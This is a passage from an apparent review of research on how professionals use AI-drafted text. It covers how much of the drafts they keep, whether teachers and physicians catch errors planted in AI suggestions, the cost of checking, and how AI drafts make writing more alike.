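This verbatim rate is close to that of Tutoria's teachers and far above any in the patient-message pilots. It is based on self-reports rather than a comparison of texts, and it counts people, not documents. It is also not evidence of over-reliance, because the raters liked the results and the bonus rewarded quality, so a participant who thought ChatGPT's press release was already good had no reason to rewrite it. Most of the improvement in quality presumably came from ChatGPT's writing, since most participants said they had added nothing to it.

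Some participants told the researchers that the tasks resembled things they had written at work, according to MIT News. But a press release for an invented product involves no facts that are available to the writer and not to ChatGPT. In a real office, the writer has to add such facts to the text, for example that the launch date has slipped or that the customer is still angry about last year's invoice.

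Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, followed with an experiment on ChatGPT in the British labor market. They mainly asked whether AI narrows the gaps between workers, as Noy and Zhang had found, and their title indicates that they were not convinced it does. A more useful study of over-reliance would repeat the study behind the 68% finding with saved drafts and people writing to their own clients.

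### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a software company. Dozens of times a day, as customers typed, an AI system suggested replies that only the agent could see. The agent could send, adapt or ignore them. The company introduced the system to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. On average, it increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by about 15%.

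The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the agent clicked to copy it or typed something very similar. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of agents followed between 23% and 50%. Because the measure includes near matches, the share of suggestions used verbatim must be lower. It also counts cases where an agent ignored the suggestion and happened to type the same standard greeting.

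Agents who followed the AI's suggestions more often in their first month with it had larger productivity gains. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed them least often and about 25% among the fifth who followed them most often.

Agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who followed more may have gained more for other reasons, and the reluctant agents might not have benefited from accepting more. The AI had learned from the company's past chats, particularly those of its best agents, so new agents had a lot to gain from its suggestions and good reason to use them. Experts would find that many suggestions repeated what they were about to type, so they would follow fewer and gain less, and forcing them to accept more could make them worse. Some agents may also have handled common problems, for which the AI had seen many examples and could suggest better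 replies.

A fairer test would randomly vary the pressure on agents to accept suggestions, for instance by making some agents click past the suggestion before they can type. Even then, the average could hide harm from suggestions that agents had been right to reject.

When the system in the study broke down unexpectedly, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, and the gain was larger among those who had followed its suggestions closely. This is some evidence that agents learned from the replies they sent and weren't just copying without thinking.

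### Suggestions on one's own text

In the largest randomized trial of AI suggestions to reviewers, the AI commented on submitted reviews rather than writing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. After a reviewer submitted a review, an AI system checked it for vague criticisms, possible misreadings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. For a randomly chosen set of more than 20,000 reviews, the system could then send the reviewer private comments suggesting improvements.

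Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and people who compared the two versions without knowing which was which usually preferred the revised one.

The 27% revision rate for reviews can't be compared with the 78% of Tutoria drafts that teachers sent unchanged, because less effort would lower the first figure and raise the second. A teacher who only approves a draft sends the AI's words, while a reviewer who does nothing leaves her own review as it was.

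The reviewer has also read the paper and formed an opinion before she sees any AI feedback. If the feedback is that "the experiments are weak" is too vague, she has to go back to the paper and decide which experiments she meant, because the feedback gives her no ready-made judgement to accept. A person who starts from a complete draft may never form her own opinion to compare it with.

A different risk with suggestions of this kind is that a reviewer might withdraw a correct criticism because the AI wrongly tells her she has misread the paper. The share of reviewers who revised doesn't measure how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the 73% who changed nothing were careless, since many of them may have had good reviews or bad suggestions.

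### Why the rates differ

The explanation with the most evidence is how well a draft fits the case. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses an AI checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The discarded drafts were more likely to leave the patient's question partly unanswered or to contain another patient's details. In the NYU study, staff also preferred drafts that were shorter, more readable and more informative. Clinicians seem to choose the better drafts, although neither finding comes from an experiment.

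Afshar and colleagues rewrote the instructions to GPT-4 halfway through the Wisconsin pilot. The share of drafts that physicians marked with a "thumbs down" then fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, which suggests that the drafts got better. Yet the share of drafts that physicians used also fell, from 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians may have made up their minds about the tool in the first months and stopped looking at the drafts. If so, they may also have stopped marking the bad ones, and the drop in "thumbs down" ratings could overstate the improvement.

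A draft can also be correct and still lack something that only the sender knows. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. The drafts were generally accurate, and much of the editing adapted them to local practice and local patients' expectations. This could explain much of the gap between medicine and Noy and Zhang's experiment, where participants knew little that ChatGPT did not. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants private facts about the client, but none of the studies here did.

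How much harm an error can do may also affect how often professionals keep AI drafts, but this hasn't been tested. A poor comment on an essay may waste a student's evening, while a poor reply to a patient can delay treatment. In one simulated study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians judged that about 7% of AI drafts for cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. The San Diego physicians kept the courtesies and rewrote the medical content, perhaps because mistakes there are dangerous, or perhaps because the AI is better at courtesies. Fear of a mistake also doesn't guarantee that people find it, since physicians have missed errors that researchers planted in such drafts.

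Drafts are less attractive when the text is quick to write. Physicians in Groningen who started from a blank page sent a median of 34 words and wrote them in a minute and a half, while Noy and Zhang's participants faced up to half an hour of work per task. But writing time can't be the whole explanation, because Tutoria's drafts averaged 43 words, about as long as the drafts in Groningen, and teachers sent most of them unchanged. None of the studies varied the length of the task to test whether people keep more of the draft when the task is longer.

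The effect of pay is harder to separate from other factors. Noy and Zhang's participants earned more per hour if they finished quickly, and they would never hear from the reader again. A salaried doctor saves only a few seconds by sending a draft unread, and if the reply is confusing, the patient will write back. But teachers are also salaried, and those using Tutoria kept far more AI-drafted text than the doctors did. No pilot with patient messages changed how clinicians were paid.

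Being watched might also make people edit more. The Colorado and San Diego systems added a line by default telling patients that a named clinician had "reviewed and edited" the message, which would be partly untrue if the clinician sent the draft unchanged. But the hospital in Wisconsin did not label individual messages, and its physicians still left only 18 drafts unchanged. Clinicians in all these pilots also knew that their employer was evaluating the tool, so the rates may change once the evaluation ends.

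Differences within medicine are as large as those between professions. In Groningen, neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, with the same software and instructions to the model. At Stanford, the average rate was 44% for primary care pharmacists and 11% for primary care nurses, although only a handful of each took part. In Colorado, however, 11 of 12 nurses said the tool helped them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians. English and colleagues suspect that nurses there receive simpler messages, which GPT-4 handles better. Giving nurses and physicians the same messages and drafts would show whether the difference comes from the staff or from the messages they receive.

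## Whether people catch a wrong suggestion

Professionals let through many of the errors that researchers plant in AI suggestions. In the largest experiment of this kind with graders, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece to review a plainly wrong score. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the team wanted to test the reassurance that "a human will check the AI's work", which people worried about AI always hear.

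The experiment covered only scores. The teachers did not read, edit or write any feedback, so the results apply to an AI's assessment of a student's work and only indirectly to drafted text.

### A wrong score that teachers could check

Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. For about half the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too generous. The researchers also randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

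Goulas and colleagues measured how far that mark was from the fair one:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

The gap was 3 in either case if a teacher left the 5 unchanged, and 0 if the teacher restored the fair mark.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
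| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, attributing it to an AI widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, as if one more teacher in ten had left the 5 instead of restoring the 8. The 22% is approximate because it depends on adjustments for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. Without them, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%, which is also a fair estimate because the labels were assigned at random.

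When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When Goulas and colleagues analyse all the teachers together, however, they report a significant difference between the harsh and generous cases.

Who had supposedly given the mark mattered less than the other reasons teachers missed the fair mark. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, the average gap from the fair mark was 1.38 points, almost half of the original error. Teachers were further off when the suggested mark was too generous, whoever had supposedly given it. Similarly, the Michigan teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter overturned about one AI label in nine but said they worried about overlooking the generous ones. However, no group in Greece marked the exercise without a suggested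 score, so some teachers may have thought that one correct part in five deserved a 3 or a 4.

Goulas and colleagues explain the AI label's effect by how competent the grader seemed. After entering a mark, teachers rated the AI or the colleague on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. The researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because they were estimated separately and overlap. On this account, a harsh mark makes an AI look rigorous in a way that a generous mark doesn't, so teachers leave the harsh mark unchanged.

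This explanation is shaky. Goulas and colleagues write that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability in the harsh case, but elsewhere they write that teachers considered the colleague more able in both cases. If the second statement is right, perceived ability can hardly explain why teachers deferred more to the AI. Teachers also rated ability after choosing a mark, so a teacher who had kept the 5 may have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. Goulas and colleagues call the evidence on mechanisms suggestive.

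The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but there is no sign that being comfortable with technology protects a grader. Scepticism did not protect the teachers as a group either, since on average they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all.

Ordinary marking is harder than this, because graders have no list of which parts of an answer are correct. But the teachers had little reason to try hard. The survey took about seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents, and no real student's mark depended on it.

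### Errors in drafted replies

Doctors have also missed errors in drafted text. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician worked through a simulation with 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

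Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

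Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, between four and eight must have edited the draft but left the error in.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, with no control group, so we don't know how many of the same mistakes they would have made on their own. The draft almost certainly caused the medication misspelling, because 13 physicians would not independently make the same typing error. But a hurried doctor might mistake a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft.

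*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that came closer to isolating the effect of bad advice. In the trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For a random half, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those offered unaltered advice.

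That average covers six cases, and both groups got the same advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the group given bad advice must have scored about 23 points lower on the other three, twice the overall difference. The study had no group without AI, so part of that gap could come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI.

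### When reviewers do better

People sometimes catch wrong suggestions. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses and usually recognized them, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. Because the 6.5% is based on their own reports, it may leave out fabrications that nobody noticed.

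Reviewers can also remove most of the errors from clinical notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of such software, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. A clinician can often compare a note with her memory of the appointment, which may make wrong statements easy to spot. Omissions are harder to spot because she has to notice something that isn't on the page. Two of the four errors in Biro and colleagues' drafts, the possible blood clot and the ketoacidosis, were omissions.

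In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program trained to identify which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help did little better than chance. The physicians could also question and examine their patients, whereas someone answering a written message has only the message and the record.

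Some experts rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, which is a mistake when both come from the same x-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement makes her more confident in a wrong reading. A grader who skims an essay could likewise become too confident in her score when the AI agrees with it.

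### Why people miss errors

#### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards the first number or text they see. A grader who reads the suggested comment "Your argument is clear" before the essay may look for clarity and find it.

An early study of drafted replies, *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), fits this explanation. In 2023, six cancer specialists in Boston answered messages from invented patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The content of the edited replies did not differ significantly from that of the drafts, but it differed sharply from that of the unaided replies. When writing unaided, the physicians more often told the patient to come in or described what they themselves would do, while the drafts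 contained more general education and self-care advice.

The physicians also agreed with each other more when they had drafts. Their average agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment when they were supposed to be using the model to express their own.

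Physicians may have stayed close to the drafts because many were already good enough. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that physicians were told to edit each draft until it was clinically acceptable, and that they judged 58% acceptable as they stood. A doctor who receives a good draft has no reason to make it resemble the reply she would have written. The real concern is the 7% of drafts that were dangerous, most of which misjudged how urgent the case was. The paper does not report how many of these were still dangerous after editing.

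*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

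People's tendency to follow wrong advice doesn't seem to depend much on whether they think it comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, in which physicians received the same wrong advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. In Greece, too, the supposed source of the suggested mark accounted for only a small part of the gap.

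#### Fluent wording

There is still little evidence that fluent writing makes an error harder to notice. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes warnings about the fluency of AI output to opinion pieces and surveys.

A suggestion doesn't have to be fluently written for people to miss an error in it. The teachers in Greece saw only a number and the radiologists only a category, and many in both groups still failed to correct the error. When the suggestion is a paragraph, fluent wording could make errors harder to catch. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a polished draft and a clumsy one and comparing how many people catch it. Clumsy wording might help people notice the error, if it makes them read more slowly.

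#### Attention and workload

Busy people have less attention for checking. Biro and colleagues list mental fatigue, workload, automation bias and a tendency to assume that the AI's answer matches one's own as possible reasons why physicians missed errors. But they did not vary the workload, so their results can't show whether a lighter one would have helped. Goulas and colleagues note that time pressure and fatigue could make people either rely more on an AI or judge more independently.

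Surveys suggest that people want to check AI output but don't always have time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they check AI output at least some of the time, but a person who checks only some of the time could still miss most errors. The paper also cites a survey in which office workers named lack of time as a barrier to thinking critically.

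Drafts may also appeal partly because they reduce mental workload, as 80% of physicians in the simulated inbox said they did. That is welcome if physicians spent less effort finding words, but the survey question doesn't rule out the more worrying possibility that they thought less about what was wrong with the patient.

People can also miss things without a heavy workload because the AI draws their attention elsewhere. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to mark was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

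#### The cost of checking

Accepting a draft takes one click, while checking it means going back to the essay or the patient's record. A sensible person would check when the following holds:

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a flawed comment wastes 20 minutes of a student's time, and checking a comment takes the grader one minute. If 12% of drafts are flawed, an unchecked draft wastes 2.4 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. If 4% are flawed, the average is 0.8 minutes, and checking takes more time than it saves. This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it succeeds only half the time, checking saves just 1.2 minutes on average even at 12%, barely more than the minute it takes.

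A grader should estimate the chance of an error for each draft separately. A grader who knows that the AI is less reliable on nearly correct answers can check its comments on those, and accept simple praise for a correct definition without checking it.

The grader in the example also spends the minute checking, while the student is the one who loses 20 minutes if an error gets through. A grader who considered only her own time would never check, so a school that wants her to check has to give her time for it or make checking quicker. In medicine, an error can do so much harm that checking is worthwhile even when errors are very rare, as when a missed case of ketoacidosis could kill a child and looking for it takes a minute.

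There is some evidence that the effort of checking a suggestion affects whether people rely on it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes earlier work in which people's attention to an AI's explanations depended on how hard the task was and what they stood to gain. They relied less on wrong advice when the explanations were easy to digest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to verify. *Think Before You Accept* studies uncritical acceptance among students revising their own writing, who may lack the knowledge to check a suggestion easily.

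Checking an open-ended answer can take as much work as producing one. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult cases, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. *Augmentation or erosion?* tentatively explains these scores by suggesting that physicians had to reason through a case themselves to know when GPT-4 was right. Some claims in a comment on an essay are easier to check than others. A grader can quickly confirm that a student never mentions sellers, but has to follow the whole argument to decide whether it is "well-reasoned".

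This explanation fits the results from Greece, where many teachers didn't restore the fair mark even though counting the correct parts of an answer took seconds. An error in a survey harms nobody, and the formula predicts little checking when the effort of checking and the harm from an error are both close to zero.

### What happens when errors become rarer

Suppose an AI writes 100 draft comments, 12 of them flawed, and graders keep 65% of the flawed ones. About eight flawed comments reach students. A better model writes four flawed comments in 100. The graders have come to trust it and keep 80% of those, so about three reach students.

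| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts per 100 | 12 | 4 |
| Share of flawed drafts kept | 65% | 80% |
| Flawed comments sent | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Errors caught | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Drafts reviewed per error caught | 24 | 125 |

Over-reliance, measured as the share of flawed drafts that people keep, has risen, but harm has fallen by more than half if the errors are equally serious. Even if the graders stopped checking altogether, only four flawed comments would go out, about half as many as with the older model. A school that judged its graders by the share of flawed drafts they kept would conclude that the better model had made things worse.

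The graders may also be right to check less. At a minute per draft, catching one error took 24 minutes with the older model and takes more than two hours with the better one. Two hours is a long time to spend correcting a vague comment about substitutes, but it is reasonable for catching a reply that would have kept a sick child at home.

People may pay less attention as errors become rarer. Biro and colleagues make this argument about their simulation, where most of the drafts were sound and the physicians may have become less vigilant as they went along. But none of the experiments described here tested this by varying the error rate. They also used far more errors than a good model would make: 22% of the drafts in the simulated inbox, 30% of the suggestions in the main mammography test and half of the cases given to one group in Pakistan. If people do pay less attention when errors are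 rare, they may miss an even larger share of them at work than these participants did. But people at work also have more at stake than someone in a simulation, which might make them more careful.

How much harm falls depends on which kinds of error remain. If better models mainly eliminate obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot and may be more damaging. In the example, total harm would return to its original level if each remaining error did about 2.4 times as much damage as before, or if the better model led graders to send about 2.4 times as many AI-drafted comments. In the second case, students could still be better off, because they would also receive many more sound comments.

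A model can also be reliable on one assignment and poor on the next, for instance because it misreads a new rubric item. Suppose the error rate jumps back to 12% while the graders continue to keep 80% of flawed drafts, as they had learned to do when errors were rare. They would then send 9.6 flawed comments in every 100, more than they ever sent with the older model. Graders could notice the change by closely checking a small random sample of drafts after each new assignment or software update, which would take little time.

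## Whether texts become more alike

A grader can catch every error in a set of drafts and still send forty students much the same comment. A reader can judge whether one text is original by comparing it with what she already knows, but she has to see many people's texts to judge whether they resemble each other. If an AI suggested the same unusual plot to a thousand novelists, their novels would be nearly interchangeable, even though each would seem original to someone who read only that one.

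### Similarity among many writers

The measures described earlier compare one draft with one final text. To measure similarity among writers, researchers compare each text with every other text on the same topic and take the average:

average similarity = sum of the similarity scores for all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A set of n texts makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three texts make three pairs and ten make 45. The score for each pair can be ROUGE-L, the cosine similarity of their embeddings or any other measure that compares two texts.

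Suppose three graders each comment on an essay that ignores how a tax affects sellers. They first write without AI, and then each starts from the same AI-drafted comment: "Who else bears the burden of the tax?"

| Grader | Without a draft | Starting from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Who else bears the tax besides consumers?" | "Who else bears the burden of the tax?" |
| B | "You need to discuss sellers too." | "Who else bears the burden of the tax? Discuss sellers." |
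| C | "Explain how the tax affects sellers." | "Who bears the burden of the tax, and why?" |

Without the draft, ROUGE-L is 0 for A and B, 0.31 for A and C, and 0.17 for B and C, an average of 0.16. With the draft, the scores are 0.89, 0.82 and 0.74, an average of 0.82. Two of the three graders edited the draft, so the verbatim rate is only one in three, which makes it a poor measure of how similar the comments have become. The students wouldn't notice the similarity, since each sees only one comment.

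### More original stories that were more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured the originality and similarity of eight-sentence stories that 293 people wrote for teenagers and young adults. Some writers worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

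Access to five ideas raised ratings of a story's novelty by 8.1% and of its usefulness (roughly, how publishable it was) by 9.0%. Access to one idea raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five, so a wider choice of ideas did little, if anything, to restore variety. They describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which may make the effect sound larger than it is, because the range depends on the two most extreme stories. It is unclear whether a reader would notice a difference of less than one point.

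### What consultants kept from ChatGPT

Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a larger experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did tasks close to their jobs. About half of them developed a new shoe by answering 18 questions that ranged from first ideas to a press release. They worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

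Human graders gave consultants who worked without AI an average of 4.4 on a ten-point scale. Consultants who used GPT-4 scored 30% higher, and those who were also trained to use it scored 34% higher. The gains were smaller, at 12% and 14%, when design students with footwear experience rated the shoe ideas one at a time for creativity.

In the first version of the study, released in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues also measured how much of the AI's text the consultants kept. Their retention score is 1 minus the normalized edit distance, in characters, between a consultant's answer and the most similar AI reply the consultant received, so an exact copy scores 1. The consultants' averages clustered around 0.87, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe as essentially copying and pasting. The score may understate copying, because an answer that combines two replies is compared with only one of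 them.

Consultants who kept more of the AI's text scored higher. An increase in retention from 0 to 1 went with a gain of 1.21 points out of ten. But these scores seem to be GPT-4's own. The fitted line starts at 7.55 for someone who kept nothing, whereas the human graders gave consultants with AI an average below 6. GPT-4, which also marked the answers, gave those consultants an average of about 8.4, which fits the line well. The result may therefore partly reflect GPT-4 rating its own text highly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also point out that people who kept a lot may have refined their prompts until the reply was good enough to keep.

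To measure variety, the researchers used the first question, which asked for at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport. They compared each idea with those of other consultants in the same group. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were more alike than ideas from consultants without it. Ideas were most alike when the researchers put the question straight to ChatGPT in 100 separate sessions. Consultants using the AI thus added some variety to what it produced, but their ideas were still less varied than those of consultants working without it.

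A company that needs only one good shoe may not mind if the ideas for it are similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that the average similarity of all the ideas doesn't show whether the best ones were alike. They kept the findings on quality in their 2026 article but left the comparison of variety out of the main text.

### The choice of model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that how similar essays become depends on the model as well as on how much suggested text writers keep. They hired 38 people to write 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. For each topic, the participants wrote ten essays alone, ten with GPT-3 and ten with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When using a model, they had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all.

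Writers accepted suggestions about 70% of the time with either model. AI text made up 36% of the average essay written with GPT-3 and 32% with InstructGPT. Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its key points and compared the essays using ROUGE-L. The average similarity was 0.154 for unaided essays, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the rise with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant.

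Only InstructGPT had this effect, and the amount of text kept can't explain why, since writers kept slightly more from GPT-3. InstructGPT's suggestions were more alike to begin with. Each time a writer asked for help, the model offered five continuations, and their average similarity to each other was 0.20 for InstructGPT and 0.11 for GPT-3. Both models are very old, but later chat assistants have had further training similar to InstructGPT's, so it is probably the better guide to them.

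### Indian and American writers

The same AI suggestions may change some people's writing more than others', depending on their culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short pieces: one on a favorite food, one on a public figure, one on a festival or holiday, and an email requesting leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 randomly chosen participants as they typed. Common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

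The average similarity between pieces by an Indian and an American on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The suggestions moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small. One Indian participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. Another, who used AI, called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

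The p-values in this study make the result look more certain than it is, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people. But a different test supports the same result. A program that guessed a writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it.

AI also widened the vocabulary of the Indian participants' essays to the level of the Americans'. This made the two groups harder to tell apart, but someone who looked only at individual essays would conclude that AI had made the writing more varied.

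### Editing whole drafts

Graders usually edit a complete draft rather than accept a few words at a time. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of editing in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, though with personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Their 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they gave the details to OpenAI's o4-mini and edited the draft it wrote to sound like themselves. A program then compared the style of the texts.

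The edited texts were more alike than the unaided ones but less alike than the unedited AI drafts. A participant's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to the participant's own unaided writing. Yet participants felt that their edited drafts represented their style just as well as their unaided writing did. A grader could be similarly mistaken in feeling that she has made a set of drafts her own.

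Recent evidence on professional writing is scarcer. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examines papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts that found language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content unchanged. Readers of a technical report may lose very little from these changes.

Uniform content is more serious. The Boston cancer specialists who edited GPT-4's drafts agreed more with one another, which is welcome when the draft is right. But if a draft is wrong, every doctor who keeps it gives the same bad advice, and a patient who seeks a second opinion may hear it again.

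### Does similarity rise with the amount kept?

If drafts resemble each other, keeping more of them should make people's texts more alike. Two comments both carry the AI's wording only if both graders kept their drafts. If graders decide independently and each keeps a share s of drafts, this happens in s² of all pairs:

| Share of drafts kept | Pairs in which both texts are the AI's |
|---|---|
| 14% | 2% |
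| 50% | 25% |
| 78% | 61% |

The top row matches the share of replies that Stanford's clinicians started from a draft, and the bottom row matches the rate at which Tutoria's teachers kept suggestions verbatim. As people keep more AI text, similarity should rise slowly at first and then faster. This could help explain why Padmakumar and He found only a small effect. If a third of each essay comes from the AI and we pair passages from two essays, the AI wrote both passages in only about one in nine pairs.

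Seeing a suggestion might also make people write more alike, even if they reject it. Padmakumar and He found no sign of this, since the phrases writers typed themselves were about as varied with AI as without it. But Doshi and Hauser gave people an idea rather than a finished story, and their stories still became more alike. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer to an AI idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen idea on the same topic.

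These findings may be compatible. Writers who adopt the same plot will produce similar stories even if they choose every word themselves, whereas accepting a suggested ending for a sentence constrains a writer much less. But Doshi and Hauser's measure can't separate borrowed ideas from borrowed wording. In grading, choosing which problem to raise is like choosing the plot, so a grader who completely rewrites an AI draft but still comments on the problem the AI picked has kept the most important part of the draft.

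Other results don't fit a simple link between how much AI text writers keep and how alike their texts become. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, AI text made up 53% of the Indians' essays and 42% of the Americans', but similarity within each group rose by about the same amount. This is a weak test, because the groups differed in other ways and the Indians changed suggestions in more of their essays.

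*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that, across 6,875 essays, AI help improved quality and made some structural features more alike but others more varied, including the range of perspectives. Giving the same model a more specific prompt made depth of argument more varied instead of less. The study did not examine students' actual conversations with an AI, so it is unclear whether their essays would change in the same way.

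Any effect may also end when people stop using the AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had been given access to AI later wrote essays without it, and the effect on the similarity of those essays was close to zero. This would be expected if the similarity came mainly from the AI's text rather than from a lasting change in how people write.

A better test would randomly assign people to edit a draft, to read a draft and then write without it, or to write without seeing one. If the texts by people who only read the draft were as varied as the texts by people who never saw it, keeping the draft's text would be the likely cause of any similarity among the editors' texts. None of these experiments made that comparison. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also did not report whether the consultants who kept the most text had the most similar ideas, which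 would have been a simpler test.

### Consistency and sameness in grading

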